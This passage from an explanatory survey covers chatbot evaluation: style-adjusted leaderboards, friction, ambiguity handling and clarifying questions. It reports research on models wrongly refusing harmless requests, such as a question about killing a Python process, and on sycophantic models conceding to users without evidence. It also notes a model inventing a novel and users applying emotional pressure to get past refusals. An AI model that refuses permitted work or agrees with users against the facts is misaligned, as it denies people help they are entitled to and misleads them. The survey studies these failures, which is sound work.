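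The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the votes can't show whether style caused a model's wins. A reply that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be better, in which case the adjustment would remove some of the credit it deserves.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied an earlier version of the idea to LLM judges, estimating which reply a judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for style, so the increase shows that the judge agreed more closely with human voters, who may also have favoured long replies.

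Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has since developed an adjustment for sentiment, again warning that positive wording may go along with quality. In May 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* announced two more corrections, both for votes collected during ordinary chats. Users had favoured the reply on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to.

### The size of the effect in 2026

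The analysis of Compar:IA by Zilinskas and colleagues gives the most recent estimates. They also used the Bradley–Terry method with added terms for style, but included vocabulary and sentence structure. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text, relative to the other reply, was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, or about 53% of votes between two equally strong models. The same increase in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds (about 52% of votes), and in variety of vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds (about 54%). Lists had no significant association with winning after accounting for the other features.

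Zilinskas and colleagues scaled the features differently from LMSYS, so their results don't show that length matters less than it did in 2024. Long replies also tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the estimate for each feature depends on which others are included. When the calculation included only formatting, the figure for bold text was about 20% on the same votes.

Bold text also had a much weaker association with winning when the user had sent more than one message before voting (3.1%, against 15.8% after a single message). Users choose whether to continue, so the difference may reflect the kind of conversation rather than closer reading.

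Effects that are small in a single vote can rearrange a leaderboard where many models have similar scores. With all the features included, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. Changes were even larger on Compar:IA's own leaderboard, which adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, switching the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

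The expectation that GPT-5.3 should lead comes from outside the votes, though it may make the new order look more plausible to people who hold it. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with an index that combines many benchmarks. Across 38 models, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. These differences could be due to chance, and they don't suggest that adjustment brings the ranking closer to measured ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They say researchers would need to vary formatting at random, while keeping the content the same, to find out whether formatting itself wins votes.

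### Why some qualities have no single correct score

After adjusting for style, we still need to know who the reply is for. Clarity, mental effort, tone, fit with the user's work and seeming human depend partly on the text and partly on the reader, while correctness depends only on the reply and the task.

| Quality | What the text settles | What depends on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The order of ideas and whether terms are explained | Which terms the reader already knows |
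| Cognitive load | How many ideas there are and how closely they are packed | Which of them are new |
| Tone fit | How formal or friendly the wording is | How formal or friendly the reader wants it |
| Workflow fit | What the function needs and returns | What the reader's own program needs |
| Anthropomorphism | Stock phrases and references to the user's situation | What the reader takes as a sign of a person |

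The developer in the bit task wants only the code and a very brief note, while the beginner wants everything explained, so no reply can satisfy both. If the developer rates a short reply 5 out of 5 and the beginner rates it 1, the average of 3 describes neither reader's experience.

A win rate has the same weakness. Suppose every beginner prefers model A and every developer prefers model B. Model A's win rate will be 70% if beginners make up 70% of the voters, and 30% if they make up 30%. Both figures are accurate for the people who voted. A tester can still judge, rightly or wrongly, whether a reply is clear, but first has to specify the reader, such as a beginner.

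Readers who agree about which reply is better on each quality may still disagree about which is better overall. Itzhak and colleagues gave their invented users weights from 1 to 5 for how much each quality matters. The beginner's weights are 5 for clarity, 5 for anthropomorphism and 2 for workflow fit, while the developer's are 3, 1 and 5. If reply A is clearer and seems more human, reply B fits better into the user's work, and they tie on everything else, A wins 10 to 2 for the beginner, but B wins 5 to 4 for the developer.

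Chen and colleagues found that real users also differ, in a stable way, in how much they favour longer replies in their ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations favoured length less. Yet using personal information to predict which reply someone would rate higher improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points. Most participants had only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's preferences well.

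## Friction, or the model resisting what the user wants

Friction often appears only when the user asks for a change, whereas a reader can usually judge clarity or tone from a single reply. Itzhak and colleagues count four kinds of resistance as friction: resisting the user's constraints, dropping a role the user assigned, refusing incorrectly and being hard to steer. Typical remarks include "would not do what I asked" and "felt gaslighting". Other researchers use the word for almost any difficulty in a conversation, which makes friction look far more common.

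The function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit can show how friction in the narrow sense differs from an error or a poor fit with the user's work.

| What happens | Problem |
|---|---|
| The function returns True for 5 and 5. The user points this out and the model fixes it. | Error |
| The function prints "Yes!" but the user's program needs the value True, which the user had not mentioned. | Poor workflow fit |
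| The user explains that the function must return True. The model apologises and sends another version that prints "Yes!" | Friction |
| The user points out that 5 and 5 do not differ at all. The model insists that they do. | Error and friction |

The definitions overlap in some cases, since a model that ignores a word limit is both wrong and resisting the user. Repeating the instruction helps distinguish a mistake from resistance, because a model that only made a mistake will usually comply the second time. A later section describes a test based on this.

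In their coding experiment, Itzhak and colleagues replaced friction and ambiguity handling with two narrower criteria: whether a reply respects the task's context and constraints, and whether it suits the intended user. Each prompt received only one reply, so a judge could see that a model had broken a constraint, but not whether it would have kept doing so after a complaint.

### When one refusal counts twice

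Refusals fall under both friction and trustworthiness, which Itzhak and colleagues define as whether the model behaves safely and predictably. A trustworthy model avoids harmful or risky advice and refuses only when it should, so this category includes complaints about both unsafe suggestions and unnecessary refusals.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user asking how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a program written in Python. For contrast, *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the harmful request "How do I shoot someone?" The table applies both definitions to these requests.

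| Request | Reply | Friction | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a Python program | Answers | No | Good |
| Stop a Python program | Refuses | Yes | Poor, because the refusal is unnecessary |
| Shoot someone | Refuses | No, because the refusal is correct | Good |
| Shoot someone | Answers | No | Poor, because the advice is dangerous |

A tester who adds up complaints by dimension counts wrongful refusals twice, because they fall under both friction and trustworthiness. If 20 complaints concern wrongful refusals, 15 concern other friction and 10 concern unsafe advice, friction has 35 complaints and trustworthiness has 30. These totals add up to 65, although there are only 45 complaints. Counting wrongful refusals separately avoids the problem.

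The person who asked about shooting someone may well find the refusal frustrating, but it isn't friction by this definition. A tester therefore can't identify friction from the user's annoyance alone, and someone has to decide whether the refusal was right.

### Measuring wrongful refusals

A model could avoid all wrongful refusals by answering everything, or avoid all harmful answers by refusing everything. Researchers therefore test models with pairs of similar requests, one the model should answer and one it should refuse. Kim and Kim pair the question about shooting someone with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "shoot" rather than to what the user wants.

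*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of requests that are harder to tell apart. Both requests concern the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Training on such pairs sharply reduced wrongful refusals of borderline requests.

Such tests depend on their designers' view of what a model should refuse. *Safety for Whom?* treats the request to persuade as the harmful one. On some subjects, a student preparing for a debate might disagree and count a refusal as friction.

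Kim and Kim traced some wrongful refusals to the examples that developers use to train models for safety, which often contain a stock refusal followed by a reason. They found that the stock refusal encouraged models to rely on superficial cues, such as a violent word. Training on the reasons alone reduced wrongful refusals and kept safety about the same.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines whether a model has to refuse more harmless requests in order to refuse more harmful ones. For 21 models with publicly available weights, the researchers measured the share of harmless prompts that each model refused and the share of harmful prompts that it answered unsafely. The table gives results for five models on the OR-Bench benchmark.

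| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Answers harmful prompts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures, while Airavata did badly on both. Llama-3-8B refused one of the harmless prompts, which asked for help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech.

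Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with how often it answered harmful ones (correlation −0.03). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.40, so a moderate trade-off remains possible. The five models in the table are also small and well behind current ones. The figures for wrongful refusals are more reliable than those for harmful answers, because the two LLM judges largely agreed on wrongful refusals but differed substantially on which answers were harmful.

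### What users say frustrates them

Awan and colleagues asked survey respondents an open question about the most frustrating limitation of chatbots and received 170 answers. The most common complaint was hallucination, meaning invented facts or citations (38 answers, 22.4%). Censorship, which covered excessive refusals and blocked creative writing, came second (26 answers, 15.3%). Another 13 answers (7.6%) concerned ignored instructions.

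Censorship and ignored instructions both fit the narrow definition of friction. If no answer belongs to both themes, they total 39 answers, about the same as hallucination. This is better evidence that users mind friction than the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, which did not offer friction as an answer. But the counts are rough, because Awan and colleagues sorted the answers themselves without measuring agreement between coders. They also warn against treating the percentages as estimates of how common each frustration is. A complaint about censorship also doesn't show that the model was wrong to refuse.

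Awan and colleagues describe a direct trade-off in which tighter filters reduce hallucination but increase censorship. This seems doubtful for many of the complaints, since a filter that blocks a violent short story doesn't prevent an invented citation. The trade-off is more plausible when a model declines questions because it is unsure of the answer.

Refusals look much less important in records of conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined samples from two public collections, one from Chatbot Arena and one called WildChat. WildChat's users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in the Chatbot Arena sample and under 1% in the WildChat sample. They were about as common before positive feedback as before negative feedback.

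These findings are compatible with the survey. Someone who receives 20 replies a day, 1% of them refusals, will get a refusal about every five days, often enough to remember. Survey respondents named the most frustrating limitation, which need not be the most frequent one. The two collections also contain conversations with much older models, and the refusal rates include correct refusals.

### Friction as any difficulty in a conversation

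Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, use "friction" to mean anything that impedes or slows a user's progress towards a goal. Under this wider definition, the user can cause friction as well as the model. A vague request counts, and so does a series of clarifying questions, which may annoy users even when the questions are sensible.

Shao and colleagues studied a random sample of 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample left out Anthropic's products for longer tasks, such as Claude Code. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. They wrote questions about them, and Anthropic ran the questions through Clio, a tool in which a language model labels each conversation and groups similar ones. The researchers received descriptions and totals for the groups.

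The first question, used for screening, was whether the conversation contained "a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment" between the user and Claude. Its examples were incorrect outputs, unmet expectations and misunderstandings. The answer was yes for 49.7% of conversations. For these, the language model described what went wrong, where the problem came from, how the user responded and whether any good came of it.

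| Where the friction came from | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| Both sides, with the user leaving something out and the model misreading the request | 42.0% |
| The model, mainly through limited capabilities (28.5%) or hallucination (8.3%) | 38.6% |
| The user, almost always through a vague request | 19.4% |

Incomplete requests played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations. Itzhak and colleagues would assign many of these to ambiguity handling rather than friction. Resistance is not among the main causes of friction, so the 49.7% is a poor measure of how often Claude resisted what users wanted.

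Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In 49.7% (coincidentally the same percentage as for friction overall), they repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting the model or pasting in a document it could not open. In another 22.3%, they reworded or otherwise changed the request. They started again within the same chat in only 0.8%, but the data could not show whether users opened a new one.

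Shao and colleagues also classed users who applied emotional or social pressure to get past a refusal as active. If the refusal was correct, the user was not repairing anything, so "recovery" is a generous word for that step.

Shao and colleagues call friction productive if it leads to clarification, learning or a better result, and unproductive if it leads to confusion, delay or no progress. A third label covers mixed outcomes. The productive share varied with what the user did:

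| User's response | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenging the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asking for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Correcting a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asking questions to find out whether there is a misunderstanding | 67.1% |
| Repairing the problem directly (all kinds) | 61.8% |

Rewording the request worked less well, with clearly unproductive outcomes in 19.8% of cases. When users reworded a request after removing an image, outcomes were clearly unproductive in 40.4% of cases.

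Someone who can correct a factual error already knows the answer, and someone who can challenge the reasoning probably understands the subject, so these users might have done well whatever they typed. The definition of "productive" also favours some responses, because it includes clarification, which is what a user who asks a clarifying question wants. The results therefore don't show that users should challenge the model more.

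Friction affected more than trivial requests. A third of the topics had both frequent friction and a high share of productive outcomes, and they contained 40.8% of the tasks with serious consequences. These topics included debugging software, developing hardware and designing a brand, which normally take several attempts even without a chatbot.

### How far to trust the 49.7%

With almost 250,000 conversations, sampling error could shift the result by only about 0.2 percentage points, but labelling errors could shift it much more.

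To develop each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels matched 56% of the time at first. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until the labels matched on every sampled conversation.

With ten correct labels out of ten, the true accuracy could still be as low as about 69%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions to fit those same ten conversations. WildChat contains conversations with older ChatGPT models, and these may go wrong differently from conversations with Claude in 2026.

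Shao and colleagues then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and checked that the answers were spread across the available categories. This check would expose a labeller that gave nearly every conversation the same label, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a labeller that chose at random would also pass.

Whether the headline figure is too high or too low depends on which mistakes are more common. If the labelling model caught 90% of the conversations with friction and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, a result of 49.7% would mean that about 42% of conversations contained friction. If it caught only 70% and wrongly flagged 5%, the true figure would be about 69%. These error rates are invented, but the ten-conversation checks don't rule them out.

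The screening question was also broad, so a conversation in which Claude made one small slip and fixed it at once could count the same as one in which the user gave up after an hour. Anthropic had removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total and probably included many refusals. The result can fairly be read as showing that about half of conversations contain some difficulty, but not that Claude resists its users half the time.

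### When resistance is useful

A model also resists the user when it corrects a false premise. Suppose a function checks whether two numbers differ in one bit. A user believes that 2 and 4 do, and asks the model to make the function return True for them. They actually differ in two bits (010 and 100), so complying would avoid friction but break a working function. If the model objects, the user may say "it kept insisting".

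The definition by Itzhak and colleagues counts refusals only when they are incorrect, but it sets no similar condition for insisting or being hard to steer. A tester who counts every instance of resistance will therefore favour sycophantic models, which agree with users when they should correct them. Only five of the 170 answers in the survey by Awan and colleagues concerned sycophancy, but user complaints won't fully reveal the problem, because people can't complain about wrongful agreement they don't notice.

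In one of Shao and colleagues' examples of unproductive friction, the model hardly resists the user. The user asked which synthesizer appears on a Roy Ayers recording, and the model suggested an ARP Odyssey. When the user said it sounded more like a Minimoog, the model said the user might be right and it could have been either. Shao and colleagues call this unproductive because the model conceded without offering evidence. By the narrow definition of friction, the model was very easy to steer, perhaps too easy.

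Students sometimes try to force this kind of agreement. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages from the accounts of 36 undergraduates over an academic year. One student wrote "i said its A, so say that". Refusing would be a fault only if the answer was A.

Ammari and colleagues call the model's failures a "productive friction" that led students to engage more deeply. For example, a chemical engineering student noticed that the model had left density out of a derivation and supplied the correct equation. Shao and colleagues make a related argument from research on human teams, where disagreement about the work can improve the result if people feel safe disagreeing.

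The evidence that friction helps chatbot users is weaker. Conversations that contained repairs were longer, but this may be a sign of trouble rather than learning, and the messages do not show what students remembered afterwards. Leaving density out of the equation was also a mistake. Correcting it may have been good practice for a student, but an engineer who needed the equation for work would have preferred a correct one. It makes sense to credit the model for a justified objection, but not for an error that the user happened to learn from.

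### Signs of dissatisfaction in conversation logs

Few users leave a rating, so developers look for signs of dissatisfaction in what users type next. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) lists several such signs for a system that finds and diagnoses failures in AI agents. The table gives the paper's example phrases and a reason each sign might mislead.

| Signal | Example | How it can mislead |
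|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Let me rephrase..." | The user may have noticed a mistake in the original request |
| Repetition | "As I said earlier..." | A user who sends the same prompt again may be checking whether the answer changes |
| Correction | "Wrong. It should be..." | The user may be wrong and the model right |
| Request for explanation | "Can you explain that?" | The user may simply be curious |
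| Negative wording | "This isn't helpful" | Some dissatisfied users stay polite |
| Abandonment | "Never mind" | A user who leaves without a word may have got what they wanted |

Politeness is a particularly poor guide. Ammari and colleagues found that students often became more polite after the model made an error. One student reassured the model that "there is no issue tho" after it gave several wrong answers to a logic quiz.

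Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues looked at examples of positive feedback and found that users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. Training a model to earn more such praise would reduce friction but make the model less trustworthy.

The signals are also hard to detect automatically. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations and asked GPT-4o-mini to find those that contained feedback of any kind. For every 100 messages that contained feedback, it found about 36 and wrongly flagged about 23 others. A newer model would probably do better, but even people do not fully agree on the labels. Agreement between the researchers (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its type.

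The way a system combines signals determines which users' conversations it flags. Zhao and colleagues multiply the labelling model's confidence in each signal by a weight, then use the highest result as the conversation's score. The weight is 1.0 for corrections, 0.8 for rephrasing, repetition and requests for explanation, and 0.5 for negative wording, changes of topic and abandonment. The system flags a conversation if its score reaches 0.7.

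A repetition detected with 90% confidence scores 0.72, which is enough. An abandoned conversation scores at most 0.5, and adding angry wording makes no difference, because the system takes the highest score rather than the sum. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues list abandonment as sufficient on its own, so the actual system may treat it differently. They tested the system on 75 artificial conversations, which can't show how well the weights suit real users.

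Users may most often respond to a bad answer by leaving without complaint. One student in the study by Ammari and colleagues asked for recent young-adult fiction, and ChatGPT recommended a novel that did not exist and gave a synopsis of it. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops or libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and stopped.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were plainly visible, and 9% were mixed. The most frequent pattern was an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation.

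A system that relies on complaints would clearly miss many failures, but the 79% is partly due to how short the conversations were. The user sent only one message in 63% of them, and so had no chance to respond to the chatbot's reply. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also collected new replies from four recent models to 2,000 of the single-message prompts. Failures became much less common, but the great majority were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies. The study also excluded conversations that consisted only of an immediate refusal, so it can't show how often users leave because a model wrongly refused their request.

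## Ambiguity handling, or what the model does with a vague request

Ambiguity handling is what a model does with an underspecified prompt, a request that leaves out information the model needs to do what the user meant. Itzhak and colleagues count both clarifying questions and reasonable assumptions as good handling. Typical complaints are "made bad assumptions" and "filled in details incorrectly". Many of their survey respondents test how models handle ambiguity, and vague requests also cause much of the friction in the wider sense.

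Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of company expenses and asks, "How much did we spend on travel last year?" The company's financial year ends in March, so "last year" could mean the calendar year 2025 or the financial year that ended in March 2026. The model can respond in four ways (the amounts are invented).

| Response | Reply | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Do you mean the calendar year or the financial year?" | Has to reply before getting a figure |
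| Assume silently | "You spent £41,200." | Cannot tell which year the figure covers |
| Assume and say so | "You spent £41,200 in the calendar year 2025." | Can see whether the model chose the right year |
| Answer several readings | "You spent £41,200 in the calendar year 2025 and £46,500 in the financial year to March 2026." | Has to pick the right figure |

A reply can also combine these, for example by giving the calendar-year figure and then asking whether the user wanted the other one.

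### When a question is worth asking

A wrong guess costs the user time, but so does a question. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. A model that assumes the likeliest reading will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so assuming costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c every time. The model should therefore ask when

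(1 − p)L > c

Suppose 80% of users who send the travel request mean the calendar year, and a clarifying question takes one minute to read and answer. If a wrong figure would waste ten minutes of the user's time, a model that assumes the calendar year would lose the user an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, so it should ask. If a wrong figure would waste only three minutes, the average loss is 0.6 minutes and assuming is the better choice. The two options are equally good when a wrong figure wastes five minutes.

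Stating the assumption lowers L, the time lost to a wrong guess, because the user can catch the mistake before acting on it. Suppose a wrong guess loses the user ten minutes if the reply doesn't name the year, but only three if it does. With a 0.2 chance of guessing wrong, the average loss falls from 2 minutes to 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking. But this works only if users read that part of the reply. If half of them overlook it, a wrong guess loses 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 minutes on average. The average loss from assuming is then 0.2 × 6.5 = 1.3 minutes, and asking is better again.

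Giving both figures may take even less of the user's time. The longer reply might take an extra 15 seconds to read, but the user gets the right figure either way. This is less practical when a request has ten possible meanings, or when each meaning needs its own long report.

Users will judge the same reply differently depending on how much time a wrong guess would lose them. Someone who wants a rough figure for a conversation might lose two minutes, while someone preparing audited accounts might lose an hour. With p still at 0.8, the first user loses 0.4 minutes on average when the model guesses, and the second loses 12 minutes. The first user may reasonably complain that the model asks too many questions, while the second may praise it for asking the same ones. The time lost to a question also varies, since a user who leaves a model to work on a long task may come back an hour later and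 find only a question.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule that also covers questions that settle only part of the matter. The value of a question is the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. The model asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the time it takes, or acts at once if no question is worth the time. For the travel request with a ten-minute mistake, the expected loss from acting now is 2 minutes. If users misunderstood the question so often that 10% of the final figures were still wrong, the expected loss after asking would be 1 minute. Asking would then save 1 minute, the same amount of time the question takes.

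Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand.

A model that applies the rule has to estimate p. Dong and colleagues asked the language model for the probabilities. In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much a model's possible answers to a prompt differ in meaning. One of their measures was higher on average for ambiguous prompts than for clear ones in all five small models they tested. But a difference in averages doesn't mean the measure can reliably tell whether a single prompt is ambiguous.

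People seem to follow roughly the same rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The customer either almost certainly wanted one kind of drink, such as a cocktail, or was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink. Uncertainty about what the customer wanted made participants more likely to list everything when the bar had two drinks of each kind, and more likely to ask a question when it had four.

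In a second experiment, participants imagined a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" On a 100-point scale, they rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask which cabinet when there were two cabinets than when there was one. A third cabinet made no further difference, even though it makes a guess more likely to be wrong. Participants were also more likely to ask when a mistake would have worse consequences, but this effect was smaller.

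### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) examined whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They used AmbigQA, a public set of factual questions, many of which have several correct answers. For example, "Who played Annie?" could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. The sample contained 425 clear questions, 575 ambiguous ones and 2,460 clarified versions of the ambiguous ones.

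Su and Cardie tested six OpenAI models (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1), two Claude 3.5 models and two Qwen2.5 models, all well behind current ones. The study had three settings:

- **Answering:** the models answered the questions, and Su and Cardie measured their accuracy.
- **Judging:** the models said whether each question was ambiguous.
- **Behaviour:** an LLM judge, GPT-5 nano, read the replies from the first setting and recorded whether each one answered, refused or asked a clarifying question.

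The table shows results for six of the models, without any background material.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
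| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised at least 60% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie suggest that models rarely ask because training rewards direct answers, though they did not test this.

The recognition figures look better than they are, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between clear and ambiguous questions. Some of these false alarms may be reasonable, because Su and Cardie treat a question as clear if it has a single reading given certain Wikipedia passages, and the models did not see those passages in this run.

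The low rates of asking may be partly due to the instructions, because Su and Cardie had told the models to answer the questions. GPT-5 nano also had no separate category for replies that stated an assumption or gave several readings, so it would have counted both as answers. The results therefore don't show how often the models made an assumption without stating it.

When Su and Cardie added the Wikipedia passages, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but most models' already low rate of clarifying questions fell, in Claude 3.5 Haiku's case from 4.9% to 2.4%. The passages can supply an actress's name, but not which film the user had in mind.

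### The cost of asking too much

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in conversations of up to ten turns. Without special instructions, these models also tended to answer immediately.

A language model played the user, but it could reveal only a fixed set of preferences. For the question "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", the set might specify the Brazilian Ronaldo rather than Cristiano Ronaldo of Portugal. The simulated user follows three rules:

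- If the model answers for the wrong player, the user corrects it by stating the preference.
- If the model asks which Ronaldo, the user states the preference.
- If the model asks about anything outside the set, such as whether to count friendly matches, the user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment".

The conversation ends when the answer fits the user's preferences. That answer can still give the wrong number of goals, so accuracy is a different measure from ambiguity handling.

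Dutta and colleagues count a wrong assumption each time the user has to correct a preference that the model had not asked about. They also count repeated and irrelevant questions. A question is repeated if it concerns something the model has already asked about or the user has already settled, and irrelevant if it concerns nothing in the set of preferences. Irrelevant questions count for less early in a conversation, when the model knows little. They call a conversation with none of these problems "clean".

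The table gives results for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA under three sets of instructions.

| Measure | No guidance | Always ask | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Turns per conversation | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions per conversation (weighted) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
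| Clean conversations | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The figures for wrong assumptions are average counts, so 0.81 does not mean that 81% of conversations contained one. In the no-guidance condition, the instructions did not tell GPT-5.4 that the questions were ambiguous, but they did tell it to mention any assumptions, so the comparison is not between asking and assuming silently. The "always ask" instructions were extreme. They told GPT-5.4 that the questions were ambiguous, and told it to clarify every ambiguity and assume nothing.

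Always asking prevented 0.53 wrong assumptions per conversation and added 2.30 turns, or about 4.3 turns per wrong assumption prevented. The turn count already includes the turns users spent correcting wrong assumptions. Always asking is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong assumption does further harm that outweighs about four extra turns, perhaps because the user would have acted on it. Many of the extra turns were avoidable. GPT-5.4 sometimes kept asking about finer distinctions within a point the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm something it had already interpreted correctly.

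The drawbacks of asking for clarification depend on the task. When GPT-5.4 had to make charts from tables of data, always asking reduced wrong assumptions from 1.16 to 0.73 and added only about half a turn. Accuracy hardly changed (69.5% to 70.1%). A table leaves less to ask about than a factual question, which can raise many side issues.

Dutta and colleagues developed the balanced instructions by reviewing mistakes in 600 conversations from the same benchmarks. The instructions tell the model to ask only when the answer would meaningfully change the outcome, put all its questions in one turn, and treat the user's answers as final. The model added about 1.5 turns for each wrong assumption it prevented, but 60% of its conversations still contained at least one problem.

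In another strategy, GPT-5.4 asked a question only if eight sampled interpretations varied enough. It made slightly more wrong assumptions this way than with no guidance (0.86 against 0.81), so measuring this variation did not help much here.

### A correct figure for the wrong question

An unstated assumption is especially hard to notice when the answer is true. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, give the example of a user asking, "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" This Indian fund comes in two versions with the same investments but different fees. Over the same three years, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of one million. Both percentages are correct, but an investor who holds one plan may receive the figure for the other.

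Yadav and colleagues call this failure "frame collapse", in which the model commits to one reading without establishing or stating it. In one experiment, they gave three models financial records with vague field names such as "growth". When the figure was not the one the user wanted, the models answered wrongly in 96 of 126 cases. With clearly labelled records that included every candidate figure, the models gave only 7 wrong answers to the same questions. Across all 162 answers based on vague records, the models asked the user a question only once.

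Some of the 96 answers were correct answers to a different question, and others were false. For instance, when asked how much new money had flowed into equity funds, GPT-4.1 reported the "growth" figure, which measured the change in the funds' total assets and so also depended on market prices. That figure was 2.9 times the actual inflow.

Some newer models still do this. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 99 of 126 cases, while GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in only 38 and mostly pointed out the gap or asked for clarification. In a second experiment, most of the 11 current models did well when given clearly labelled figures for both plans, and usually gave both. Yadav and colleagues designed the experiments to show how these failures arise and do not estimate how often they happen in ordinary use.

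An LLM judge can miss the problem too. Yadav and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the data and a definition of every field, but not what the user had meant. It passed 42 of 52 answers that had chosen another reading of a vague question without saying so. A judge that checks only whether a figure matches the data has no grounds to fail these answers, so the grading instructions need to require that the reply state how it interpreted the question.

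They also tried to prevent the failure by having a small model check the data against the question before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but the number of replies that asked the user a question rose from 1 to 33. The model also asked a question in 21 of 53 cases where clearly labelled data made one unnecessary. They calculated that the check is the best policy only if an unnecessary question is between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer. If it is less bad than that, the model might as well always ask, and if it is worse, the model should skip the check.

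### Matched versions of the same request

A test that contains only ambiguous requests can't show how often a model asks about clear ones. The test by Dutta and colleagues has this limitation. It penalises repeated and irrelevant clarifying questions, but a model could do well on it and still ask for clarification when a request is already clear. A fair test of the travel request needs at least three versions of it.

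| Version | Request | Good response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "How much did we spend on travel last year?" | Asks, names the year it assumed or gives both figures | The model misses the ambiguity or does not disclose its choice |
| Clear | "How much did we spend on travel last month?" | Gives the figure | If it asks which month, it may be reacting to the word "last" |
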